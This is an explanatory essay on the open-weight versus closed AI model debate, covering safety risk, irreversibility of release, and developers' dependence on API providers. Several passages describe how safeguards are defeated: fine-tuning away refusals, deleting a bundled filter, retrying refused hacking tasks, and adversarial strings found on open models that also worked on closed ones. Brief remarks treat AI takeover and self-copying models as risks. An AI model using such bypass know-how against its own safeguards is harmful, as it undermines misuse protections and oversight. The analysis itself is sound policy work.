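# Open and closed AI models: safety risk and developers' dependence on API access

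## Open weights, API access and how the dispute began

A large AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the program and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. After training, the weights determine what the model produces for any given input. Most of the expense of developing a model goes into producing its weights, so anyone who has the file has the result of that spending. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

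The developer of an AI model decides who gets the file containing its weights. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Others keep their models closed, storing the weights on their own or a partner's servers and selling access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests to the model and receive answers. The dispute over this choice is about both safety and economics. People disagree about whether it is more hazardous to publish weights, which may put dangerous abilities beyond anyone's control, or to leave them with a handful of companies. The economic concern is that a business built on an API depends on a supplier that can cut it off, raise prices or enter its market.

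### What a download hands over

Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines, or on rented ones, without sending anything to the developer. A hospital or a bank can therefore use it on records that aren't allowed to leave the building. But some models are too large for many users' own machines. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, published in December 2026, has about 1.1 trillion weights. Even at one byte each, they fill more than a terabyte of memory, so many of its users will rent the hardware.

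Anyone with a copy of the model can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. This takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. People fine-tune open-weight models for minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists other methods that need no new data: quantization stores the weights less precisely so that they fit on a smaller machine, pruning deletes some of them, and merging combines several models into one. Researchers can look inside the model and test it in ways that an API does not allow. Anyone with a copy can also use fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals.

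A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the ability to withdraw them, watch what people do with them or make anyone install a correction. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which stops casual users, but people who already have the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral published one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. Licences restore little of this control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta's licence forbids military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

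### One request through an API

An API customer never receives the model's weights. Suppose a software firm sells insurers a letter-drafting tool that relies on a closed model. When a clerk uses the tool, it sends the text to the provider along with a key that identifies the firm's account. The provider's server first checks that the account is in good standing and has permission to use the model. An input filter, often a smaller AI model, then checks the request for signs of misuse, such as an attempt to make a weapon, and can block it. If the request passes, it goes to the main model, which has itself been trained to refuse some requests. An output filter checks the answer before the server sends it back. The provider also logs the exchange so that its staff or software can look for suspicious patterns across many requests and close the account if they find them. Anthropic, which makes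 the Claude models, automatically screens requests for hacking and biological-weapons risks and can shut accounts down, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Providers arrange these steps differently. Bengio and colleagues find that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. Some use cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and others use the fine-tuning that certain providers offer through the API. The provider can still respond. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists the options: update the filters, revoke access, monitor use, or shut the system down entirely.

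A download includes only one of the five steps, the model with its trained refusals. The account check, both filters and the log stay on the provider's servers. Whoever runs the copy may install replacements, but nobody can force them to install any.

### Open-weight and open-source

Companies and newspapers often call any downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer need not release data it has no right to share,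 but it must describe that data in full.

Few models meet the definition of open-source AI. OSPO Alliance (2025), a network that promotes open-source practice inside organisations, gave Pythia and OLMo as examples and listed Llama and Mixtral among the many commercial models that do not meet it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe the definition requires. Nvidia publishes a good amount, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models, according to Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026).

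The missing data and code matter a lot to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model, but less to the dispute over release, because the weights alone are enough to run and repurpose a model. Bengio and colleagues set out the release options as a series of steps. The table follows those steps and adds OLMo as the example of a fully open model.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
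|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer uses the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API | Send requests from their own programs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the provider's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
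| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | Also study how the developer built it, within limits on use | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | All of this, with no limits on use | OLMo (Ai2) |

A developer can move a model down this table, toward open weights, at any time, but can't move it back up once the weights are public. A developer who is unsure therefore has a reason to wait, and the early history of the dispute consists largely of attempts to release models slowly.

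### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019 but held back the full version, citing fears of misuse such as mass-produced fake news. It published a small version first, then larger ones, and the full version in November. Policy writers call this a staged release. Each stage gives researchers time to look for problems before the next. After that, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model for almost six years.

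Meta instead tried to limit who could get its model. In February 2023 it offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had put the files on BitTorrent. That July Meta released the weights of its successor, Llama 2, openly and allowed most commercial uses. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes the largest version of Llama 2 as the first open model to approach the frontier, the level of the best models of the day.

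An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 called for a study of models with widely available weights, and NTIA collected 332 public comments before it reported in July 2024. It concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA advised the government to monitor open models, particularly how long they took to match new abilities in closed models, and to be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. The agency conceded that, under this plan, proof of danger might emerge only after developers had already built or released the dangerous models. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

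In the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Chinese developers then became particularly important suppliers of open-weight models. OpenAI resumed publishing weights in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss. Before release, it fine-tuned them for harmful purposes to see how dangerous someone could make them, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability.

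Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published Kimi K3 in July 2026, and an open letter that month argued for open models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote in the September edition of its report that "Washington debated a ban and declined it". The argument has since become a dispute between executives. Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants the United States to develop more open models, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours more caution. Both have money at stake, because Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

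### Where things stand in December 2026

Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China publish model weights, as do Mistral in France and Meta and Nvidia in the United States. Amazon, also in the United States, began doing so on 1 December with Ergo. Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed. OpenAI and Google have published weights for some models but keep their strongest ones behind an API.

The best models are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis built to track ability over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1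 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

These figures depend heavily on which tests are used. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) overhauled its other main measure, the Intelligence Index, so that 60% of it now uses private test sets or held-out answers. With the change, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares models across 17 benchmarks, also shows open models further behind on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months).

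In Amazon's launch figures (2026), for example, Ergo scored 74.2 and Opus 5.5 scored 71.3 on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. But on software tasks drawn from Amazon's business and kept out of training, Ergo scored 65.4 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3.

The most likely explanation is that questions from public tests, or similar ones, end up in the training data, either deliberately or by accident. Private tests may instead happen to cover the kinds of work at which closed models are strongest. Either way, three months looks like the low end of the range. As Raschka notes, laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the lag behind their best internal work even longer. The lag in a particular ability, such as hacking, may differ from the overall lag and needs to be measured separately.

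Open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier for more than two years, but it is much less clear whether they are catching up. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1. On the Progress Index, however, R1 was 130 days behind at its release, while Llama 3.1 had been only 71 days behind six months earlier, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026.

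### Two questions, one decision

How much harm strangers could do with a model is a separate question from how much power its supplier has over customers. A modest model that drafts insurance letters might be harmless to publish, but a firm that built its product on it would still be stuck if the provider kept the model closed and doubled the price.

But a developer cannot decide them separately, because both depend on the same powers. A check that blocks a suspected attacker can also block a paying business. A provider that can correct a dangerous model overnight for every user can use the same control to change or retire a model that a customer's product relies on. Governments can use these powers too. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) described a June 2026 export restriction as an "effective banning" of Claude Fable 5. Customers with few alternatives are most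 affected, and a review of the 2025 market in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects AI, counted only four substantive providers of closed models, compared with many more providers of open ones.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these powers over the version people have downloaded, whether it would have used them for good or bad purposes. Users may still have to rent hardware, and the developer may keep the next version closed. A rule that blocked a model's release because of its hacking ability would also deprive a small software firm of the copy it had planned to fall back on.

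## The case that open release is dangerous

Most people who argue that publishing weights is dangerous have particular models in mind, and many of them are happy for developers to publish the rest. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some AI models can give serious help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological attack, or soon will.
2. Developers can't force filters, monitoring or account bans onto downloaded copies, and anyone with a copy can undo its trained-in refusals.
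3. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
4. In some fields, attacking is easier than defending.
5. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model therefore creates a lasting risk, which the developer could have limited by keeping the model closed.

The most prominent recent version comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

### Amodei's position

In July 2026, after Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed an open letter against restrictions. Google and OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety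 concerns to defend its business.

Amodei replied in a 27 July post on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He agreed with much of the letter and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

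His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger does not depend on whether that government publishes the weights. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

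His secondary concerns are misuse and the possibility that powerful models have serious alignment problems, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. For these risks, he does think open-weight models may be more dangerous than closed ones, whichever country they come from, because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them.

Amodei proposes three measures. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It should also crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release. The chip and distillation measures mainly address his fear of authoritarian governments, so only the testing proposal bears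 directly on whether a developer should publish a given set of weights.

Amodei's denial that he wants a ban is accurate but narrower than it may sound. In June, he had proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. If the government blocked most strong open-weight models on these grounds, the result would look a lot like a ban on them. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls Anthropic's statement ambiguous, since the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

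Sacks is right that Anthropic would gain from tighter rules on its open competitors, which is a reason to check the premises carefully. But people with different interests also hold most of them. Among them is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models and has nothing to sell. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes its models' weights, accepts that release is irreversible and that users can remove refusals.

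### Which models are dangerous enough

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed version of the argument. It conceded that the models of the day had arguably not crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks, but recommended assuming that the next generation could. Anthropic had estimated that year that models might substantially help with biological misuse within two to three years.

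That forecast has held up fairly well. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attack code without human guidance. The evidence for hacking is stronger, because failing to rule out a capability is much weaker evidence than demonstrating it.

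This argument applies to very few models. A model that transcribes speech is of no use to a terrorist, and neither Amodei nor Seger and colleagues want to stop anyone from publishing it. But open models can lose this exemption as they gain new abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If that lag persists, an ability that only closed models have in spring will be available for download by winter, unless open developers hold it back.

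### What a copy does without

A downloaded model's main built-in protection is its training to refuse harmful requests, and this protection is weak. Even fine-tuning methods designed to resist tampering fail after minutes of retraining on a few dozen examples, according to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025). Developers can package a filter with the weights, but Seger and colleagues note that users could remove the one supplied with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting a single line of code. Sometimes attackers can get past refusals without modifying anything. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but it complied after the testers tried again a few times.

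Publishing one model's weights can weaken the safeguards on other models. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private.

Cost is also a small barrier. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while the hardware to run it rented for about $4 an hour. Today's largest models need far more hardware, but an attacker may need to run one only briefly, since finding one serious vulnerability can be enough for an attack.

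The best reply is that a developer can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that an attacker who removes the model's refusals gains little dangerous knowledge. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) suggests that this may work for biology, where much of the knowledge consists of specific laboratory protocols and results that a model learns from particular documents. The company also warns that a capable model might work out what its developer removed. Hacking looks harder to filter out because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. If filtering works, it weakens the argument against open release much more for biology than for hacking.

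### Why recall matters

AISI concluded in a July analysis that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Seger and colleagues had already written that there is no "undo" function.

Safety updates don't solve the problem, because users of an open model can refuse them. People usually have good reason to install an ordinary software update, which fixes faults that could hurt them. But a safety update to an AI model often removes a capability. An attacker will refuse the update, and so may an artist whose image generator would stop producing nudes.

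A developer who publishes weights therefore has to judge both how the model behaves now and how it might behave once other people fine-tune it, connect it to new tools and combine it with other models, perhaps using techniques that nobody had invented when the developer ran its tests. In his June essay, Amodei compares AI models to aircraft and calls for dangerous releases to be "blocked or reversed". An aviation regulator can ground a plane after a crash, but nobody can reverse a release of open weights, so tests before release have to catch every danger.

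Irreversibility matters much less if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. The harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible is called its marginal risk. Thinking Machines relied on this reasoning when it published Inkling and Inkling-Small. It found that models that were comparable or stronger in the dangerous fields were already available for download, and concluded that its own were unlikely to add material risk.

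One weakness of this reply, which Bengio and colleagues point out, is that small increases can add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5% over the one before, the risk ends up 63% higher than it began, even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. The reply also depends on what "already available" means, because an ability that people can reach only through a monitored API isn't available to attackers in the same way as a file on their own computer. The inability to recall weights therefore matters most for the first release that makes a dangerous ability freely available, and much less for the tenth model with the same ability.

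### Attack and defence in biology

Amodei thinks broad access to AI is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, whereas the July open letter asserted that it helps defenders more. For example, he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case.

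He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists designed the first vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genome, but clinical trials and manufacturing took most of 2020, and vaccinating the public took much longer. AI might shorten the design work, which was already quick. If a model saves both sides a month of expert thinking, the attacker may be nearly finished, while the defender still has to run trials, build factories and vaccinate millions of people.

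Seger and colleagues concluded that openness in AI tends to favour attackers, although it has generally helped defenders in software. They called this conclusion tentative because the balance varies by model and by field. Using a framework by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, they explained that attackers would probably find many software flaws anyway, plenty of people can help fix them, and the fixes usually work and can reach millions of computers overnight. Flaws in AI models are harder to diagnose, the fixes are partial, and nobody can make users adopt them.

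There are good reasons to doubt the biology example. Vaccines aren't the only defence, and some defences work before an attack begins. Many would-be attackers would have to order DNA from a commercial supplier, which can check the sequence and the customer. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, thinks much better screening could remove most of the risk from models that merely help amateurs, but not from models that can speed up advanced weapons research.

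Alexander adds that bioterrorists have mostly been ineffective. In Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups, the median number of deaths is zero. He expects AI to make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he expects a small attack in between to push governments to act. But if a government banned open release then, it could only stop new models, because the weights already released would remain in circulation. His argument therefore works only if abilities grow gradually from one release to the next, so that the models already released are still fairly weak when the first attack comes. Alexander admits that attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

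Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Testing can show how much a model helps an attacker, but not whether DNA suppliers will screen their orders or how fast a country can make vaccines. Bengio and colleagues cite one study finding that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, which is weak support for such an important premise. Even so, making a pathogen is faster than protecting a population from it, which makes biology the strongest case for keeping some weights private.

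### Accepting the danger and still not opposing release

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts most of the biology argument. He guesses that publishing models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with keeping such models closed and well guarded. Most of these expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He puts the increase at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An increase of 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires an increase nearer 0.3% or some possibility of a much worse pandemic. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

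He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of openness would outweigh this. Yet he thinks releasing the models would probably do more good than harm, because he puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study how to prevent that, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He won't campaign for release, which he calls "a large tax in blood", but he thinks people worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against it either.

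He expects open release to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. Openly releasing models that greatly accelerate research into new biological weapons would probably be harmful too.

Few people will share all of Greenblatt's numbers, but he shows that someone can agree that a release creates a lasting risk and still think it worthwhile. Anyone arguing that a developer should keep the weights private also has to compare the risk with the benefits and ask whether the developer could provide those benefits another way. Greenblatt himself says the case for open weights would be much weaker if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

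### Testing, delay or no release

People who accept that open release is dangerous propose different responses. Amodei wants tests to decide how open a model can be. Özcan and colleagues also want openness to depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (August 2026) calls for mandatory assessments that include open models, but acknowledges that some of the most disturbing recent incidents involved closed ones. OpenAI signed the open letter but also wants a national framework for open models, which it has not described in detail, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

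Seger and colleagues argued that developers should not publish some highly capable models, "at least not initially", because better safeguards and a better-prepared society might make release safe later. Thinking Machines would also release models in stages, giving defenders early access and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, opposes any open release of the largest models. In *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, Balakrishnan and McIntyre quote him comparing open release to "being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops. The comparison assumes that big models are already that dangerous, whereas supporters of testing want to find out whether they are. Hinton's position is also unusual as a political demand. Alexander wrote in August that most AI safety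 organisations had stayed neutral on open weights and that he knew of none that had made opposing them central to its work.

Whether delaying an open release amounts to refusing it depends on the danger. A few months' delay gives software companies time to find and patch flaws before attackers get the same model. But a developer that waited for vaccine production to become fast enough might wait for years, and by then its model would be obsolete.

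## The case that closed gatekeeping is the greater hazard

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, its managers decide who may use the model, for what and at what price, and a government can order them to decide differently. Some people see this arrangement as a danger in itself. Put as premises, their case is:

1. Advanced AI gives economic and political power to whoever controls it.
2. If the best models stay closed, a few companies hold that power, along with any government able to direct them.
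3. When everyone relies on a few providers, one breach, bad decision or shutdown affects all their customers at once.
4. Restrictions on open models bind law-abiding people more than attackers.
5. Many independent examiners find faults that one company misses.

Closed models therefore aren't safe by default. Some people go further and call closure the greater hazard, which is harder to show because it requires comparing the dangers of closure with those of release.

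### From Howard's essay to the July letter

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, made an early version of the case in July 2023, when politicians and AI companies were discussing licences for powerful models. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that strict licensing and surveillance would probably fail or backfire, and might undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment. Under such a regime, only those who could train or steal the strongest models would have full use of them, and Howard's main fear was that they could become more powerful than the governments meant to supervise them. Everyone else would lose the means to study the models and counter their harms.

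If thieves can take a closed model's weights, as he argues, then keeping the weights private offers less protection than it seems to, but if the weights were published, anyone could get them without stealing them.

Three years later, much of the industry backed a similar argument in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter of 24 July 2026. Microsoft "shepherded" the letter, according to the software developer Simon Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without paying top prices for every task, create competition among developers, clouds and chip makers, and keep customers from being locked into one provider. On safety, they argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a small number of them creates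 single points of failure. They ask the US government to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. This addresses hacking, but the letter does not mention biological weapons, where the case for keeping some weights private is strongest.

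### Who signed, and when

Nvidia's copy of the first version has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla, but not OpenAI, Google, Amazon or Anthropic. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), datelined the same day and published the next, includes OpenAI among 32 signatories. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI both signed over the weekend. By 2 August, Willison counted 235 names, including Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Microsoft reported more than 270 on 3 August and later closed the list, which Anthropic never signed.

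OpenAI's signature was surprising because Axios had reported two days before the letter that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But signing required little of OpenAI and Google, since the letter commits nobody to publishing anything and the word "premature" leaves room for restrictions later. Both companies still keep their strongest models closed, so their signatures are weak evidence that they consider such models safe to publish.

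### Power in a few hands

Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running strong models takes so much computing, as Kahn reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026). Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that a closed path could concentrate power more than anything in the history of capitalism, especially if AI transforms the economy. That condition matters because the more transformative someone expects AI to be, the more reason they have to worry both about who controls it and about terrorists downloading it.

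OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5, and Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future ones closed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary responding to this pattern among American developers, calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to automate their work with tools rented from a handful of companies. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, grants that many leaders of the closed laboratories are thoughtful, but replies that "good intentions are not a governance system".

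The best evidence that governments can direct these companies comes from June 2026. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, US officials told Anthropic that no foreign national could use that model or Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because checking nationality across a shared cloud service was impractical, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* (2026). They stayed off for nearly three weeks, Axios reports in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The order cut off every customer, including those in allied countries, but it could not have switched off a copy running on a British company's own servers. The British government has since begun assessing what it would cost the country to lose access to American models, according to a Financial Times story that Kahn summarises.

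But a company that controls a model can also refuse a government. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Publishing a model's weights takes a means of control away from governments, but it also lets an army download the model and use it for those purposes even if the developer objects.

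Open weights also spread power less widely than the word "open" suggests. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that AI models, unlike ordinary software, need computing power, further training and oversight that only a few organisations can currently provide. It proposes publicly funded infrastructure to fill the gap. *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters* similarly warns that talk of openness can distract from how concentrated the industry remains. A startup that can't afford the hardware for a large open model still has to rent it. It can choose between cloud companies, since any of them can run the same weights, but the owners of chips and data centres keep their power.

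Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 report that opposed publishing some highly capable models, wrote *Democratising AI* with colleagues. The paper, listed by the research organisation GovAI, separates four goals of democratisation: letting more people use AI, letting more people build it, sharing the profits, and giving more people a say in the rules. Publishing weights directly serves the first two. It doesn't give the public a say, because the developer alone decides whether to publish, and people who were never consulted bear the risk if the model turns out to be dangerous.

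Whether concentration is worse than misuse depends partly on which of them people could undo. Competition authorities can act against a dominant company, and a rival can weaken it by publishing a model, but nobody can recall published weights, which favours caution about release. Howard, though, fears companies so powerful that nobody could act against them, which would make concentration permanent too. The industry doesn't look like that yet, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones and limit the closed companies' power. The concentration argument is therefore weakest while developers keep publishing strong models, and it would become much stronger if a government stopped them.

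### Whom a restriction binds

Governments can restrict open models by forbidding people to use them or developers to publish them. Once the weights are public, a ban on use mainly hurts people who obey it, as Amodei himself argued in July.

Anthropic made a related argument about its own models in June. It called the government's order disproportionate and said that the ability in question was widely available elsewhere, including from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Around 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter protesting that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The Next Web sees the same logic in the July letter, which Anthropic wouldn't sign, but acknowledges that Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it controlled, and that giving away the weights would have ended that control. But anyone who accepts that the June order hurt defenders more than attackers should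 expect some restrictions on open models to do the same. In July, for instance, closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the logs of an attack on its systems, so the company turned to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2.

A rule against publishing a model's weights prevents everyone outside the developer, including attackers, from getting them unless somebody steals the file. But a government can enforce the rule only on developers under its authority. If the United States stopped Amazon from publishing a model while a Chinese company offered an equally capable one, attackers would use the Chinese model and the American rule would achieve little.

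Amodei recognises this problem in his July post for Anthropic, where he wrote that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons. If he is right, governments could keep a few very dangerous models out of attackers' hands. Without an agreement, the claim that restrictions mostly bind the law-abiding is largely correct for any ability a developer abroad is willing to publish. Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to publish. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after Fable 5 went offline and cited the order as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American models, and its shares rose 33%.

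### How far the software analogy goes

The July letter begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who published their code so others could study, change and improve it. Software written by their successors now supports most of the internet. The signatories say this history showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and they expect the same to be true of AI.

A researcher who has a model's weights won't lose access if the provider closes her account, and a colleague can repeat her experiment years later on exactly the same model. AI Frontiers adds that auditors can check an open model for hidden faults before a business puts it into a product. An API customer can test the model's answers but usually has to trust the provider about everything else.

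The comparison with open-source software fails when it comes to reading. A programmer can see that a line of source code is wrong, but nobody can read through billions of weights to find the one that makes a model give bad medical advice. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, objects that the signatories have quietly replaced "transparent, so safe" with "testable, so safe". The criticism is fair, because testing is valuable but testers mostly find the faults they think to look for. Even readable code needs someone to read it. The Heartbleed bug sat in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for about two years before anyone reported it.

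The larger failure concerns repair. Someone who finds a bug in open-source software can often write a short correction, which users everywhere can install once the project's maintainers accept it. A model has no faulty line to replace, so the developer usually has to train it further and publish a new version, while the old copies stay in circulation. A commentary in AI Frontiers counted over 140,000 models derived from Meta's Llama and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen by August 2025. It presents these numbers as a sign of healthy experimentation, which they are, but a hidden fault in Qwen could pass into thousands of derived models, and each owner would have to find and fix it. A popular open model can therefore be a single point of failure as well. The provider of a closed model could correct the fault for every customer overnight, if it knew about the fault and wanted to fix it.

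Outside examiners improve safety by making it more likely that someone notices a fault. The benefit is greatest for faults that users want to remove, such as errors in medical advice. It is much smaller for misuse, because attackers will keep the old copy of the model.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means companies bend regulation to serve themselves, for example by supporting safety rules that their competitors can't afford to follow. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser, accuses the closed laboratories of doing this. "They won't stop until they kneecap open source," he wrote in July. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, explained Anthropic's reluctance to sign the letter by saying that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy".

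Some evidence of lobbying supports the charge, but it is thin. According to PPC Land, an anonymous source told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies approached the Trump administration every three to five months with a proposal to ban open-source models. The source apparently didn't name the laboratories, so this does not contradict Anthropic's statement that it has never advocated a ban.

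A better version of the charge doesn't depend on anyone's motives. AI Frontiers explains that closed developers can comply more easily with export controls, licensing and uncertain liability rules because they control who uses their models. A developer that has published its weights can't monitor what people do with them on their own computers. A law that makes every developer answerable for what users do will therefore favour closed companies, even if none of them lobbied for it.

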